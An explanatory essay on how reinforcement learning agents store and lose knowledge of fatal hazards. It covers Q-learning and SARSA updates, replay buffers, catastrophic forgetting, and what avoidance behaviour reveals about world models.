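# Whether learning agents remember what killed them, and what this shows about their world models

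## What an agent can keep when an episode ends

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers often train and test agents in games, where an agent may attempt the same level thousands of times and die in most of the early attempts. The question of what an agent keeps from a death concerns both memory and world models, the learned predictors that some agents use to work out what will happen next. An agent that stops dying at a certain spot may only have learned to turn left there, even though it looks as if it foresees the danger.

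Suppose an agent walks down a corridor toward an exit, and a guard behind the second doorway shoots it dead. The game restarts with the agent at the entrance and the guard behind the same doorway. Whether the agent walks into the same shot depends on whether the first one changed something in the agent that survives the restart. Depending on the agent, there are between one and about half a dozen places where such a change could be stored.

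Researchers use real tests much like this. ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, part of the documentation for a research platform built on the shooter game Doom, describes a level called Deadly Corridor, with six monsters that shoot from the sides and a green vest at the far end. The agent earns reward in proportion to how much closer it gets to the vest, loses reward for moving away, and loses 100 points for dying. An agent that ignores the monsters and runs straight for the vest dies on the way.

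### Rewards, episodes and resets

At every step the agent receives a state, meaning whatever information it has about its situation (often just the picture on the screen), and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and most methods count later rewards for less than early ones. The quantity to maximize from step t onward is the return:

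G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives ten steps from now counts as a loss of about 91, so the guard can affect an agent's choices while it is still some way from the doorway.

An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting state to success, death or a time limit. A hazard is anything in the environment that ends the episode or does heavy damage, such as the guard, a pool of lava or a long fall. The reset returns the environment to a starting state between episodes.

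An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. In some agents, this part is called the actor. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates the future reward to expect from a state or an action. A world model predicts what happens next, given the current situation and an action. Some world models include a continuation head, which predicts whether the episode continues or ends. The agent can chain these predictions into an imagined rollout, a sequence of steps that the world model generates in place of the real game, and train its policy on it. Many capable agents have no world model.

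A reset moves the agent back but doesn't by itself erase anything the agent has learned. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) isolates the effect of resetting. Its agents jump back to the start at random moments in training, with a fixed probability at each step. The jump leaves the table or network that holds their value estimates unchanged and triggers no update. It only changes which stretches of experience the agents train on. A death differs from a bare reset because it can bring a penalty, which the agent can learn from.

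A reset doesn't always restore the environment completely. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes. After most episodes, the system therefore just returns to the home screen, and changes to files or the clipboard can survive into the next attempt. If a corridor were reset this way, the next episode might start with the guard's gun already empty.

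*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) proves that an agent's first and second attempts have exactly the same probability distribution if the policy's weights stay fixed, the agent's internal memory starts blank both times, both attempts begin in the same state, and the environment responds to each state and action with the same probabilities as before. The same start and policy give the same odds for the first action, the same environment gives the same odds for the next state, and so on to the end. If the guard killed the agent with probability 0.8 the first time, the probability is still 0.8 the second time. The agent may still survive its second attempt by luck, so one survival is very weak evidence that anything has changed.

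A real drop in the death rate must therefore come from a change in how the agent acts or a change in the environment. Hiremath focuses on the environment. In simulations of content spreading through a network, a repeated harmful cascade reached 98% of its original peak when the network's responses stayed the same, and 33% when the network steered the spread away from places with a record of harm. An experimenter has to rule out this kind of help from the environment before crediting the agent.

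### Where knowledge of the guard can sit

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the memory of language-model agents into three forms: parametric memory in the network's weights, latent memory in its hidden internal states, and token-level memory in separate, inspectable units such as lines of text. These categories also work for game-playing agents, though it helps to split the weights by what they compute.

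The death can change the policy's weights so that the agent is less likely to walk on when the second doorway comes into view. It can also change the value function's weights so that the function assigns a low value to states near that doorway. Neither change needs to encode anything about guards, but the world model's weights can encode that a step past the doorway leads to a figure with a gun, a large loss of reward, and the end of the episode.

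A replay buffer is a store of past experience from which the agent goes on training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual format of one entry:

e_t = (s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}, d_t)

For each step, a replay buffer stores the state, the action, the reward, the next state, and a flag for whether the episode ended. The flag is the same for a death and a successful exit, so only the reward and the recorded states distinguish them. The agent does not consult an ordinary buffer while it plays, so the buffer affects its behavior only through training. The *Guide* recommends a buffer partly to reduce forgetting. An agent that has passed a hard level may lose the skill while it spends the next 10,000 steps failing at a later one, and the buffer lets it keep training on the old level. But the buffer's size is limited, and once it is full, new entries replace the oldest.

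The memory state is the internal activity of a recurrent network, or the context of a transformer, and it changes during play while the weights stay fixed. According to *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of agent memory, designers typically clear the memory of a single run when the episode ends. But in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), the memory state carries over between episodes and returns to its initial value only when the larger task changes. Carrying it over can do harm. In *Mem-X*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, and had to clear one agent's recurrent state before every episode because the agent otherwise stopped at once. Presumably the leftover state still suited the end of a route, where stopping is correct.

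Some agents built on language models also write notes. A note such as "guard behind second doorway, shoots on sight" can be stored in a file that neither the reset nor any training changes. It helps only if the agent writes it, keeps it when editing the file, and retrieves it at the right moment.

| Store | What a reset does to it | What further training does to it | What an observer could measure |
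|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Nothing | Can strengthen the avoidance or overwrite it | Probability of each action at the doorway; death rate with the weights fixed |
| Value weights | Nothing | Can move the estimate either way | Estimated value near the doorway, against the value of safe spots |
| World-model weights | Nothing | Can sharpen the prediction or overwrite it | Predicted next state, reward and chance of the episode ending after a step toward the guard |
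| Replay buffer | Nothing | Draws samples from it; new experience pushes out old entries once it is full | Whether the death is still there, and how often training draws it |
| Memory state | Usually clears it; some agents carry it over | Changes how the network produces and reads it, so old saved states go stale | Death rate with the state kept, against the death rate with it cleared |
| Written notes | Nothing, if the file lies outside the game | Leaves the text alone; can change how the model uses it | The text itself; whether the agent retrieves it; death rate with the note removed |

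### Learning, holding, acting and applying

A report that an agent "remembers" the guard can conflate four questions: whether the agent learned the hazard, whether it still holds that knowledge, whether it acts on it, and whether it applies it elsewhere. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

An agent can avoid a danger without learning anything about it. It might avoid the second doorway only because a coin lies in a side passage that happens to bypass it. The guard never kills this agent, but it would die if the coin were moved. Shi and colleagues met a related problem in their navigation tests, where the directions refer to places from earlier episodes. On the hardest level, one agent reached its destination in 28% of the tasks but also passed through the remembered places in the right order in only about 6%, so reaching the goal was poor evidence that it had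 used its memory.

An agent can lose what it has learned when it later trains on something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, an agent that reliably avoids the guard may then train for a week on a level without guards, and the new training can change the weights that produced the avoidance. A test straight after the death would miss this loss, so a claim about retention needs a second, later test.

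An agent can also retain knowledge of what killed it and still die the same way. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, found a similar split between knowledge and behavior in small agents that learned four grid-world tasks one after another. On one early task, the world model still distinguished rewarding steps from unrewarding ones as well as it ever had, but the policy's score fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6. An agent may also repeat a death because dying sometimes leads to a higher score. Under a scoring rule like that of Deadly Corridor, an agent that earns 150 points for progress and then loses 100 when the guard kills it finishes 50 points ahead of one that never leaves the entrance. If the agent has found no safer route, its repeated deaths don't show that it failed to learn what kills it.

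An agent that has learned to avoid the guard behind the second doorway may still walk into an identical guard behind the third, or in a corridor with different wallpaper. If the task changes and it is told to find the guard, it may not know where to go, even though it has spent hundreds of episodes avoiding that spot. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general weakness of knowledge stored in weights. Networks tend to learn information in the form that the training task required, and often can't use it for a sufficiently different task. For example, a language model trained on "X is Y's son" can fail to produce "Y is X's parent", but does so easily when the original sentence is in its context. If the paper is right, a stored record of the death, if the agent can retrieve it, might be usable in ways that the knowledge in its weights is not.

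### Memory within an episode and across episodes

Papers that credit an agent with "long-term memory" can mean quite different things by it. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, propose definitions that rest on counting. Write n_envs for how many environments the agent trains in, and n_eps for how many attempts it gets in each one. The agent's memory is declarative if

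n_envs × n_eps = 1

and procedural if the product is greater than 1. An agent that glimpses the guard, backs off and keeps clear of the doorway for the rest of the episode uses declarative memory (1 × 1 = 1). An agent that dies and then avoids the doorway on its next attempt uses procedural memory (1 × 2 = 2).

This puts the boundary at the reset, which suits the guard example, though the labels fit less well. Cherepanov and colleagues tie declarative memory to facts, such as the location of an object, and procedural memory to reusable skills. But "the guard is behind the second doorway" is still a fact after the restart, and an agent with a notebook can keep it as one. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, handles this by dividing memory into in-episode and cross-episode, and separately into knowledge and execution. The guard's position would be cross-episode knowledge,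 and a practiced way of slipping past the guard would be cross-episode execution. "Memory within an episode" and "memory across episodes" are plainer terms, and they don't imply a split between facts and skills.

Within an episode, Cherepanov and colleagues separate short-term from long-term memory, and here the definition depends on the agent. Its context length K is the number of past steps that it can process at once. If an event begins at step t_e and lasts Δt steps, and the agent needs the information at step t_r, the gap between them is

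ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

The agent needs only short-term memory when the gap ξ is at most its context length K, and long-term memory when ξ is larger. If the guard steps into view at step 40 and withdraws at step 44, and the agent reaches the doorway at step 60, then ξ = 60 − 40 − 4 + 1 = 17. This is a short-term problem for an agent with a context of 20 steps and a long-term problem for one with a context of 10.

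Careless tests can make short-term memory look like long-term memory. Cherepanov and colleagues gave a transformer agent with a context of 14 steps a task in which it had to recall a cue when it reached the end of a corridor. When the gap between cue and recall varied from 7 to 22 steps, the agent scored well and seemed to have long-term memory, because its success in the shorter corridors hid its limit. When they fixed the gap at 22 steps, it failed.

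Even long-term memory in this sense lasts only until the episode ends. An agent can remember something from hundreds of steps earlier and still begin its next attempt with a blank memory state. Testing for memory across episodes requires a different experiment, in which the experimenter lets the guard kill the agent, restarts the game with the weights fixed, and compares the agent that keeps its memory state or notes with the same agent after a wipe. Hiremath's theorem implies that the guard will kill the wiped agent as often as before, if the agent started its first attempt equally blank and the corridor has not changed.

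## How a single death changes what an agent has learned

When the guard behind the second doorway kills the agent, the agent receives at most two pieces of information: a reward, often negative, and a signal that the episode has ended. A learning rule has to turn these into a lower chance of walking through that doorway next time. The easiest rule to follow by hand is Q-learning. The agent keeps a value estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s, and corrects it after every step:

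Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s' is the state that follows, and the max term is the estimated value of the best action available there. The sum r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a') is the target, and the target minus the old estimate is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error each update corrects. If s' ends the episode, no further reward can follow, so the target is just r.

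### The corridor as a table of values

Suppose the agent stores every Q(s, a) as a separate entry in a table. All entries start at 0, death gives a reward of −1, every other step gives 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 1. At the second doorway the agent can step through, which is fatal, or turn aside. The first death changes the value of stepping through to 0 + 0.5(−1 − 0) = −0.5. Each further death halves the remaining distance to −1, so the value is −0.75 after the second death and −0.875 after the third.

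The agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate, so one death is enough if another action is worth more than −0.5. Turning aside is worth 0 here, so the agent turns aside on its next visit, even though it has learned only half the true penalty for meeting the guard. If turning aside led through acid and was worth −0.8, the agent would need three deaths, because two would lower its estimate for the fatal action only to −0.75. A slower learner needs more deaths. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the fatal action takes seven deaths to fall below −0.5.

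Most agents act at random some of the time to explore, so an agent that has learned to turn aside at the doorway may still step through now and then. Suppose this happens in three episodes in a row. Q-learning leaves the value of walking up to the second doorway at 0 throughout, with no penalty for standing next to the guard, because the target for that step uses the best action at the doorway, which is to turn aside.

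SARSA, whose name lists the items it uses (state, action, reward, state, action), replaces the best next action with the one the agent actually takes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

This makes SARSA an on-policy method, which means it estimates the value of the agent's actual behavior, including its random moves. The table shows both methods over the same three fatal episodes.

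| Deaths so far | Step through the second doorway (both methods) | Walk from first to second doorway: Q-learning | Walk from first to second doorway: SARSA | Walk from entrance to first doorway: Q-learning | Walk from entrance to first doorway: SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.875 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |

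In the second fatal episode, the SARSA agent walks up to the doorway and then goes through it, an action it now values at −0.5, so the value of the approach falls to 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. In the third, the value of the step from the entrance falls too. These earlier values partly recover once the agent mostly turns aside at the doorway. If random moves take it through on 5% of its visits, the value of the approach settles at around −0.05, and the agent will take any detour with a smaller penalty than that.

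A standard exercise shows the same difference on a larger grid. The agent walks from one end of a cliff to the other and moves at random 10% of the time. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off. SARSA learns a longer path away from the edge and scores better during training. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods learn the shortest path.

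Q-learning does lower the value of earlier steps after a death when no action at the doorway is safe. If the guard shoots the agent whatever it does there, the values of both actions drop to −0.5 after one death each, and the next time the agent walks up to the doorway, the value of that step falls to −0.25. So Q-learning penalizes the last step at which the agent could still have avoided the death. If one agent keeps well away from the guard and another stops right beside it, the first hasn't necessarily learned more about guards, since the two may differ only in their update rule.

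### When death carries no penalty

In many games, dying ends the episode without a penalty. The target for the fatal action is then 0, so a death changes nothing in a table of zeros, and the agent learns from it only if it had expected some reward. Suppose the exit lies beyond the guard, and the agent has slipped past often enough to value stepping through at 0.8. A death with no penalty lowers this value to 0.4, while a death with a reward of −1 lowers it to −0.1. If a side passage is worth 0.3, the penalized agent switches to it after one death, while the unpenalized agent tries the guard again.

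When rewards are mostly negative and death carries no penalty, an agent can score higher by dying early. If it loses 0.1 points per step and the exit is 20 steps away, it loses 2 points by reaching the exit and fewer by dying sooner. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) derives the extreme case for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. For this agent, death is the worst possible outcome if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they all lie between −1 and 0. An agent with negative rewards might therefore walk into the guard in every episode because it has learned that the guard will kill it.

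Even when a game penalizes death, the agent may not receive the full penalty. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that some agents trained on Atari 2600 games keep only the sign of each reward. Such an agent would treat the 100 points that Deadly Corridor deducts for dying the same as one point lost for stepping backward.

Many Atari games give the player several lives, and the player often loses no points when a life ends. The target for the fatal action is then the value of starting the next life, which may be nearly as high as the action's previous value. If the agent valued the action at 0.8 and values the start of the next life at 0.7, then with α = 0.5 the death lowers the action's value only to 0.75. Machado and colleagues point out that agents trained this way often have difficulty learning what a lost life means.

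The Deep Q-Network (DQN), an influential Atari agent from 2015, got around this by treating each lost life as the end of a training episode. This makes the target 0, so the value in the same example drops to 0.4. But this overstates the loss, since an agent with four lives left still has most of its game ahead. Machado and colleagues recommend against the practice, partly because it relies on game-specific information and partly because earlier work found it can lower scores. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) tested both settings in *Dopamine*, a software package for such agents. Ending episodes at a lost life raised scores in some of the simpler games, but they turned the setting off by default, noting that it stops the agent from learning the true consequences of losing a life.

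Researchers still use the loss of a life as a training signal, despite the advice against it. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a game continues until all lives are gone, but each lost life counts as the end of the episode for the network that estimates future task reward. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested agents with and without this kind of signal on Atari games and concluded that their scores are not comparable. The same paper manually added a reward of −1 for each life its Super Mario Galaxy agent lost. If an agent avoids death in any of these setups, the experimenter has helped it learn that death is bad.

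### How training elsewhere can undo the lesson

A table entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that state. If the agent never steps through the second doorway again, the value −0.5 stays there for good. But a game with a screen full of pixels has far too many states for a table, so most agents compute their values with a neural network, and every value then depends on the same set of weights. When training adjusts the weights to correct one value, others move too. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call this side effect churn. To a first approximation, an update on the step (s, a) changes the value of some other step (s̄, ā) by

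ΔQ(s̄, ā) ≈ α δ ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)

where δ is the prediction error on (s, a), and each gradient ∇Q lists how strongly a value responds to each weight. The dot product is large when the two values rely on the same weights.

A network with two weights can show the damage. Let the value of stepping through a doorway be w₁, plus w₂ if the wallpaper is green. The guard's doorway has green wallpaper, so its value is w₁ + w₂, while a safe doorway elsewhere has value w₁. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.25. A death worth −1 at the guard's doorway moves both weights to −0.25, which lowers that doorway's value to −0.5, as in the table. The safe doorway's value also falls, to −0.25, although nothing bad has ever happened there.

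Now the agent trains on the safe doorway, which leads to an exit worth +1. The prediction error is 1.25, so w₁ rises by 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.3125, which also raises the value of the guard's doorway to about −0.19. After a second success, the guard's doorway is worth about +0.05. Turning aside is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers to walk into the guard. It has not met the guard since he killed it, so this changed preference is a small example of catastrophic forgetting.

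The network could represent both outcomes. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, it values the safe doorway at exactly 1 and the guard's doorway at −1, and training that alternated between the two would approach those weights. The agent forgot the danger because it trained on one doorway without the other. The same shared weight had earlier lowered the value of doorways the agent had never tried, so the overlap that lets a network generalize from a death also lets later training erase what it learned.

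Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure this overlap as the dot product of two loss gradients. The product is positive when training on one example helps with the other and negative when it hurts. In their Q-learning agents, trained on three Atari games, an update had little effect even on states a few steps away, less than a tenth of the effect in a network trained on fixed target values. Taken alone, this suggests that a death teaches the agent little about nearby states and that later training does little harm to what it learned.

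But Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, found considerable harm when they compared whole segments of a game. They divided games by the score reached so far, trained an agent on one segment, and measured its prediction errors on the others. In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced errors elsewhere, but in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of varied rooms and traps, training on any of the first five segments increased errors in all the others. The two findings are compatible, because small effects can add up over many updates, and distant parts of a game may require quite different values.

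Fedus and colleagues then copied agents that had stopped improving and trained each copy only from the point where the original got stuck. The copy could learn the later part of the game without damaging what the original knew about the earlier part. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent got stuck at about 6,600 points, and its copy reached 14,500. The median gain across the whole set of Atari games was 25%, and neither a larger network nor twice as much training came close to that. This is good evidence that interference limits learning within a single game. Showing that an agent dies again in an old spot takes a direct test of its behavior, because higher prediction errors alone don't establish it. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides looser evidence of a link between interference and behavior, since agents with more interference,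 by the paper's measure, also had less stable performance.

Small changes in an agent's value estimates can change its behavior, because it chooses actions by how their values rank. Tang and Berseth cite a 2022 result by Schaul and colleagues in which one ordinary update to a variant of DQN changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer. The rate depends heavily on the agent's design. In the game Phoenix, *Beyond The Rainbow* measured 3.8% for its full agent and between 0.5% and 11% when single components were removed. The version that reached 11% also had by far the smallest gap in value between its two best actions, 0.055 compared with 0.282 for the full agent. A death with a large penalty should create a wide gap, so the agent's avoidance of the guard is probably more stable than its average preference, at least at first.

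### What the replay buffer still holds

The obvious remedy is to keep training on the old death from the replay buffer. According to *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026), nearly every deep reinforcement learning method that can learn from old experience keeps the last one million steps and samples them uniformly at random. Even DreamerV3, an agent with a world model, does this. A common batch size is 32 steps, the default in Dopamine.

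With these settings, a single death makes almost no immediate difference. Once the buffer is full, each step has a 32 in 1,000,000 chance of being in a given batch, so on average it takes 31,250 batches for training to first draw the death. Agents typically train on one batch for every four steps of play, so this takes 125,000 steps, or 250 episodes of 500 steps each. The guard could kill the agent many more times in the meantime. Training draws the death about eight times before it leaves the buffer.

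Most agents die often while learning. Suppose the guard kills this agent 1,000 times, spread evenly over its first million steps, and the agent then avoids him perfectly. After those million steps, deaths make up 0.1% of the buffer, and a batch contains 0.032 of them on average, or about one death in every 31 batches. How that share changes afterwards depends on what the buffer discards.

| Total steps played | Buffer that keeps everything | Buffer that keeps the last million steps |
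|---|---|---|
| 1 million | One death in 31 batches | One death in 31 batches |
| 1.5 million | One in 47 | One in 63 |
| 2 million | One in 63 | None left |
| 10 million | One in 313 | None left |

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the size of the buffer as an effective half-life for experience. But a half-life implies gradual decline, whereas an agent with the usual kind of buffer stops replaying deaths completely after one million steps without one. The term is slightly more accurate for a buffer that keeps everything, where the agent only replays deaths less often.

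Prioritized replay can change this rate. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes how it gives each stored step a priority and draws the step with a probability proportional to that priority. If every death had ten times the priority of an ordinary step, the rate at one million steps would rise from one death in 31 batches to one in about three. But priorities usually follow the prediction error, so a death loses its higher priority once the agent has learned to predict it. Prioritized replay also can't draw a step that has left the buffer. Fedus and colleagues found that it could make interference worse in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent trained almost entirely on the first stage early on, and later it trained at times only on the last stage it had reached. They add that uniform sampling can also shift training toward one stage, because an agent produces more experience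 wherever it is stuck.

A buffer can also keep a random sample of the agent's entire history, a method known as reservoir sampling. After ten million steps, a reservoir with room for one million would still hold about 100 of the 1,000 deaths, and a death would appear about once every 313 batches, the same rate as with a buffer ten times the size. Panahi and colleagues found that storing isolated steps like this hurts performance. The target for each step depends on the value of the next state, and if no stored step starts from that state, training never corrects its value. The steps leading up to a death would have this problem, but the death itself should not, because its target is just the reward.

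Their own method keeps a chain of longer jumps, each covering several steps, and in twelve Atari games it matched a standard buffer with 10 to 50 times less storage. But it blurs the record of a death. If the agent dies on the seventh step of a jump, the buffer keeps only the first state and action, the summed reward, and the fact that the episode ended, so training attributes the loss to an action taken six steps before the fatal one. That may work well if a guard shoots anyone in the corridor, but the agent would learn the wrong lesson if the guard shoots only those who step through the doorway.

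### How avoidance removes its own evidence

An agent that successfully avoids the guard stops adding deaths to its buffer and stops finding out whether the guard is still there. Its belief about the doorway can then become wrong in two ways.

An agent can lose a correct belief that a guarded doorway is deadly. After its last deaths there leave the buffer, it keeps training on other doorways that turn out to be safe, and the value it assigns to stepping through the guarded one gradually rises until it tries again. The guard kills it, and new deaths enter the buffer. An agent in this cycle would seem to forget the guard periodically, even though its learning rule never changed.

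A false belief can also persist. A learner that repeats what went well and drops what went badly will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying those options, but not its underestimates, because it stops trying those. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and they developed it to explain why people and organizations avoid risky or unfamiliar options.

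Q-learning can fall into the same trap. Suppose the guard is usually asleep, so that stepping through the doorway leads to an exit worth +1 eight times in ten and to a death worth −1 twice in ten. The average is +0.6, which is better than the 0 for turning aside. Consider an agent with a table, α = 0.5 and no random moves, which tries the doorway first. Its first death, whenever it comes, moves the doorway's value halfway to −1. Since the value was under 1, it is now negative, and the agent never tries the doorway again. About 89% of such agents would give up on the better route within ten attempts. With α = 0.1, an agent that survives its first two attempts values the doorway at 0.19, and a death on the third only lowers this to about 0.07, so it keeps trying the doorway.

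A learner can underestimate an option even if it doesn't avoid it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner that draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is 0. It draws ten more if the first two look good, but only one more if they look bad. If the first two average +1, the ten later draws bring the expected final average down to about 0.17. If they average −1, the single later draw brings it up only to about −0.67. Over all cases, the learner's estimate averages −0.141 when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.705 when it is 5. The bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling, but it is larger when payoffs vary widely, as they tend to for hazards.

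Whether a belief about danger fades or lasts depends mostly on how the agent stores it and what it trains on afterward. Fading is more likely when a network shares weights between dangerous and safe places, when the agent keeps training on safe places that look similar, and when the buffer is short compared with the time since the last death. A false alarm is more likely to last when the belief is stored in a table, in frozen weights or in a written note, or when the buffer keeps old deaths indefinitely. It is also more likely to last if the agent learns a lot from a single outcome and rarely acts at random. Some of these conditions therefore preserve both true and false beliefs. Denrell and March similarly argue that less reliable recall reduces people's bias against risky options but makes them persist longer with options that really are bad.

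Random exploration helps counter both errors, but it also causes deaths. Dopamine's default agent moves at random 1% of the time during training. With two actions at the doorway, random moves take it through on about 0.5% of its visits. If it reaches the doorway once every 500 steps, the last million steps contain 2,000 visits and about ten trips through. If the guard is awake, the agent dies on all ten trips, and about one training batch in 3,125 includes one of those deaths. If the guard is usually asleep, about eight of the ten trips end at the exit, which gives the agent some evidence that it has been taking the wrong route.

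## When avoiding a danger is evidence of a world model

At least three mechanisms inside an agent could make it turn away from the second doorway, and an observer who sees only the turn can't tell which one caused it.

An agent with a *stored value* has only a low number for stepping through the doorway. An agent with a *score-only model* predicts the reward that each action brings and the value of the situation that follows, so it can add up the score of a whole plan before it moves. An agent with a *guard model* predicts what the guard will do, such as turn around, raise his gun and fire. If the agent finds out that the gun is empty, it can use this fact to reassess the doorway only if it has a guard model.

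Researchers could call either the score-only model or the guard model a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. An agent described as having a world model may therefore still be unable to predict the guard.

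### What a score-only model can leave out

Suppose the guard kills the agent on 80% of its trips through the doorway, for a reward of −1, and on the other 20% the agent slips past him to an exit worth +1. The average reward is −0.6. A model in which stepping through always ends the episode with a reward of −0.6 gives the correct value for every policy, so an agent that plans with it chooses as well as one with a perfect model. But the model contains no guard or exit, and it predicts a reward the agent never receives.

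Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this kind of agreement exactly. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, let

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s')]

This is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions that π takes in s and the outcomes that can follow. A model has its own version, T̃_π, which uses the predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

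T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

The smaller these sets are, the more a model can get wrong. A corridor with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 free transition probabilities. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, equivalence for two sufficiently different policies and five independent functions can leave up to 100 of them undetermined. With ten independent functions, the model must have the true probabilities.

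An agent doesn't need the true probabilities to plan well. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that the model give each policy its correct value. Even when this condition covers all policies, many models usually meet it, and the best plan in any of them is also the best plan in the real environment. Features that don't affect the reward can behave in any way inside such a model. For example, if the color of a guard's hat doesn't affect the score, the model may change it at every step.

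The information a model leaves out can be relevant to its task. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained a model similar to DreamerV3's on images that encoded four hidden quantities alongside a distracting pattern. A simple readout of the model's internal state recovered only 10% of the quantities' variation when the training target was a single value that depended on all four, but 76.5% when the targets were the four quantities themselves. In a different setup, where the model already learned the quantities by reconstructing each image, a single reward was enough. A model that learns to reconstruct the screen may therefore represent a visible guard even if its reward signal wouldn't have made it do so.

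A world model's predictive accuracy doesn't always match its usefulness. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) analyzes models that make transition errors but still rank policies correctly. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a world model written as code that was accurate to within a billionth on everything its test covered, but nearly useless for planning.

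### What MuZero's model can evaluate

MuZero, a game-playing agent that matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi, learns a model close to the score-only kind. Its training compares the model's predicted rewards, values and action choices with the results of play and of the agent's own search. The model is not trained to predict the next screen.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well such models predict reward. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. When the agents followed their own policy, the prediction error was close to zero for short sequences of actions. It grew steadily as the sequences got longer, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training had covered.

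They then ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three environments, the less likely a sequence was, the worse the model predicted its reward. This applies to the guard because an agent that has learned to avoid him rarely takes the actions that lead past him. Its model is probably least reliable about the place where the agent used to die.

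MuZero plans by searching through possible futures, and its policy network normally steers the search toward actions the agent already favors. Jinke He and colleagues removed this steering and replaced the agent's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result depended on the model itself. The unsteered search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the steering restored, planning never beat the policy network alone in Breakout. It did in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than the same search achieved with a perfect model.

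MuZero's success doesn't show that it could use its model to plan a route past the guard. Steering the search toward familiar actions probably hides the model's errors. He et al. warn against extending the finding to agents that add other training signals, and they didn't separately measure how well the model predicts crashes or lost balls.

### What an agent with many goals must contain

Under some conditions, an agent's behavior alone reveals a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can reach many different goals. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent takes a goal as input and always picks the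 same action for the same goal and history.

A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the first doorway, then step through, then return to the entrance", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The experimenter can then recover an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

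|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the guard kills with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for an agent that handles goals of depth 11 and at most 0.06 for one that handles depth 101. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, because the permitted error can exceed the probability itself. If a hazard strikes 1% of the time, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 1.5 percentage points, so even a very capable agent may treat the hazard as impossible.

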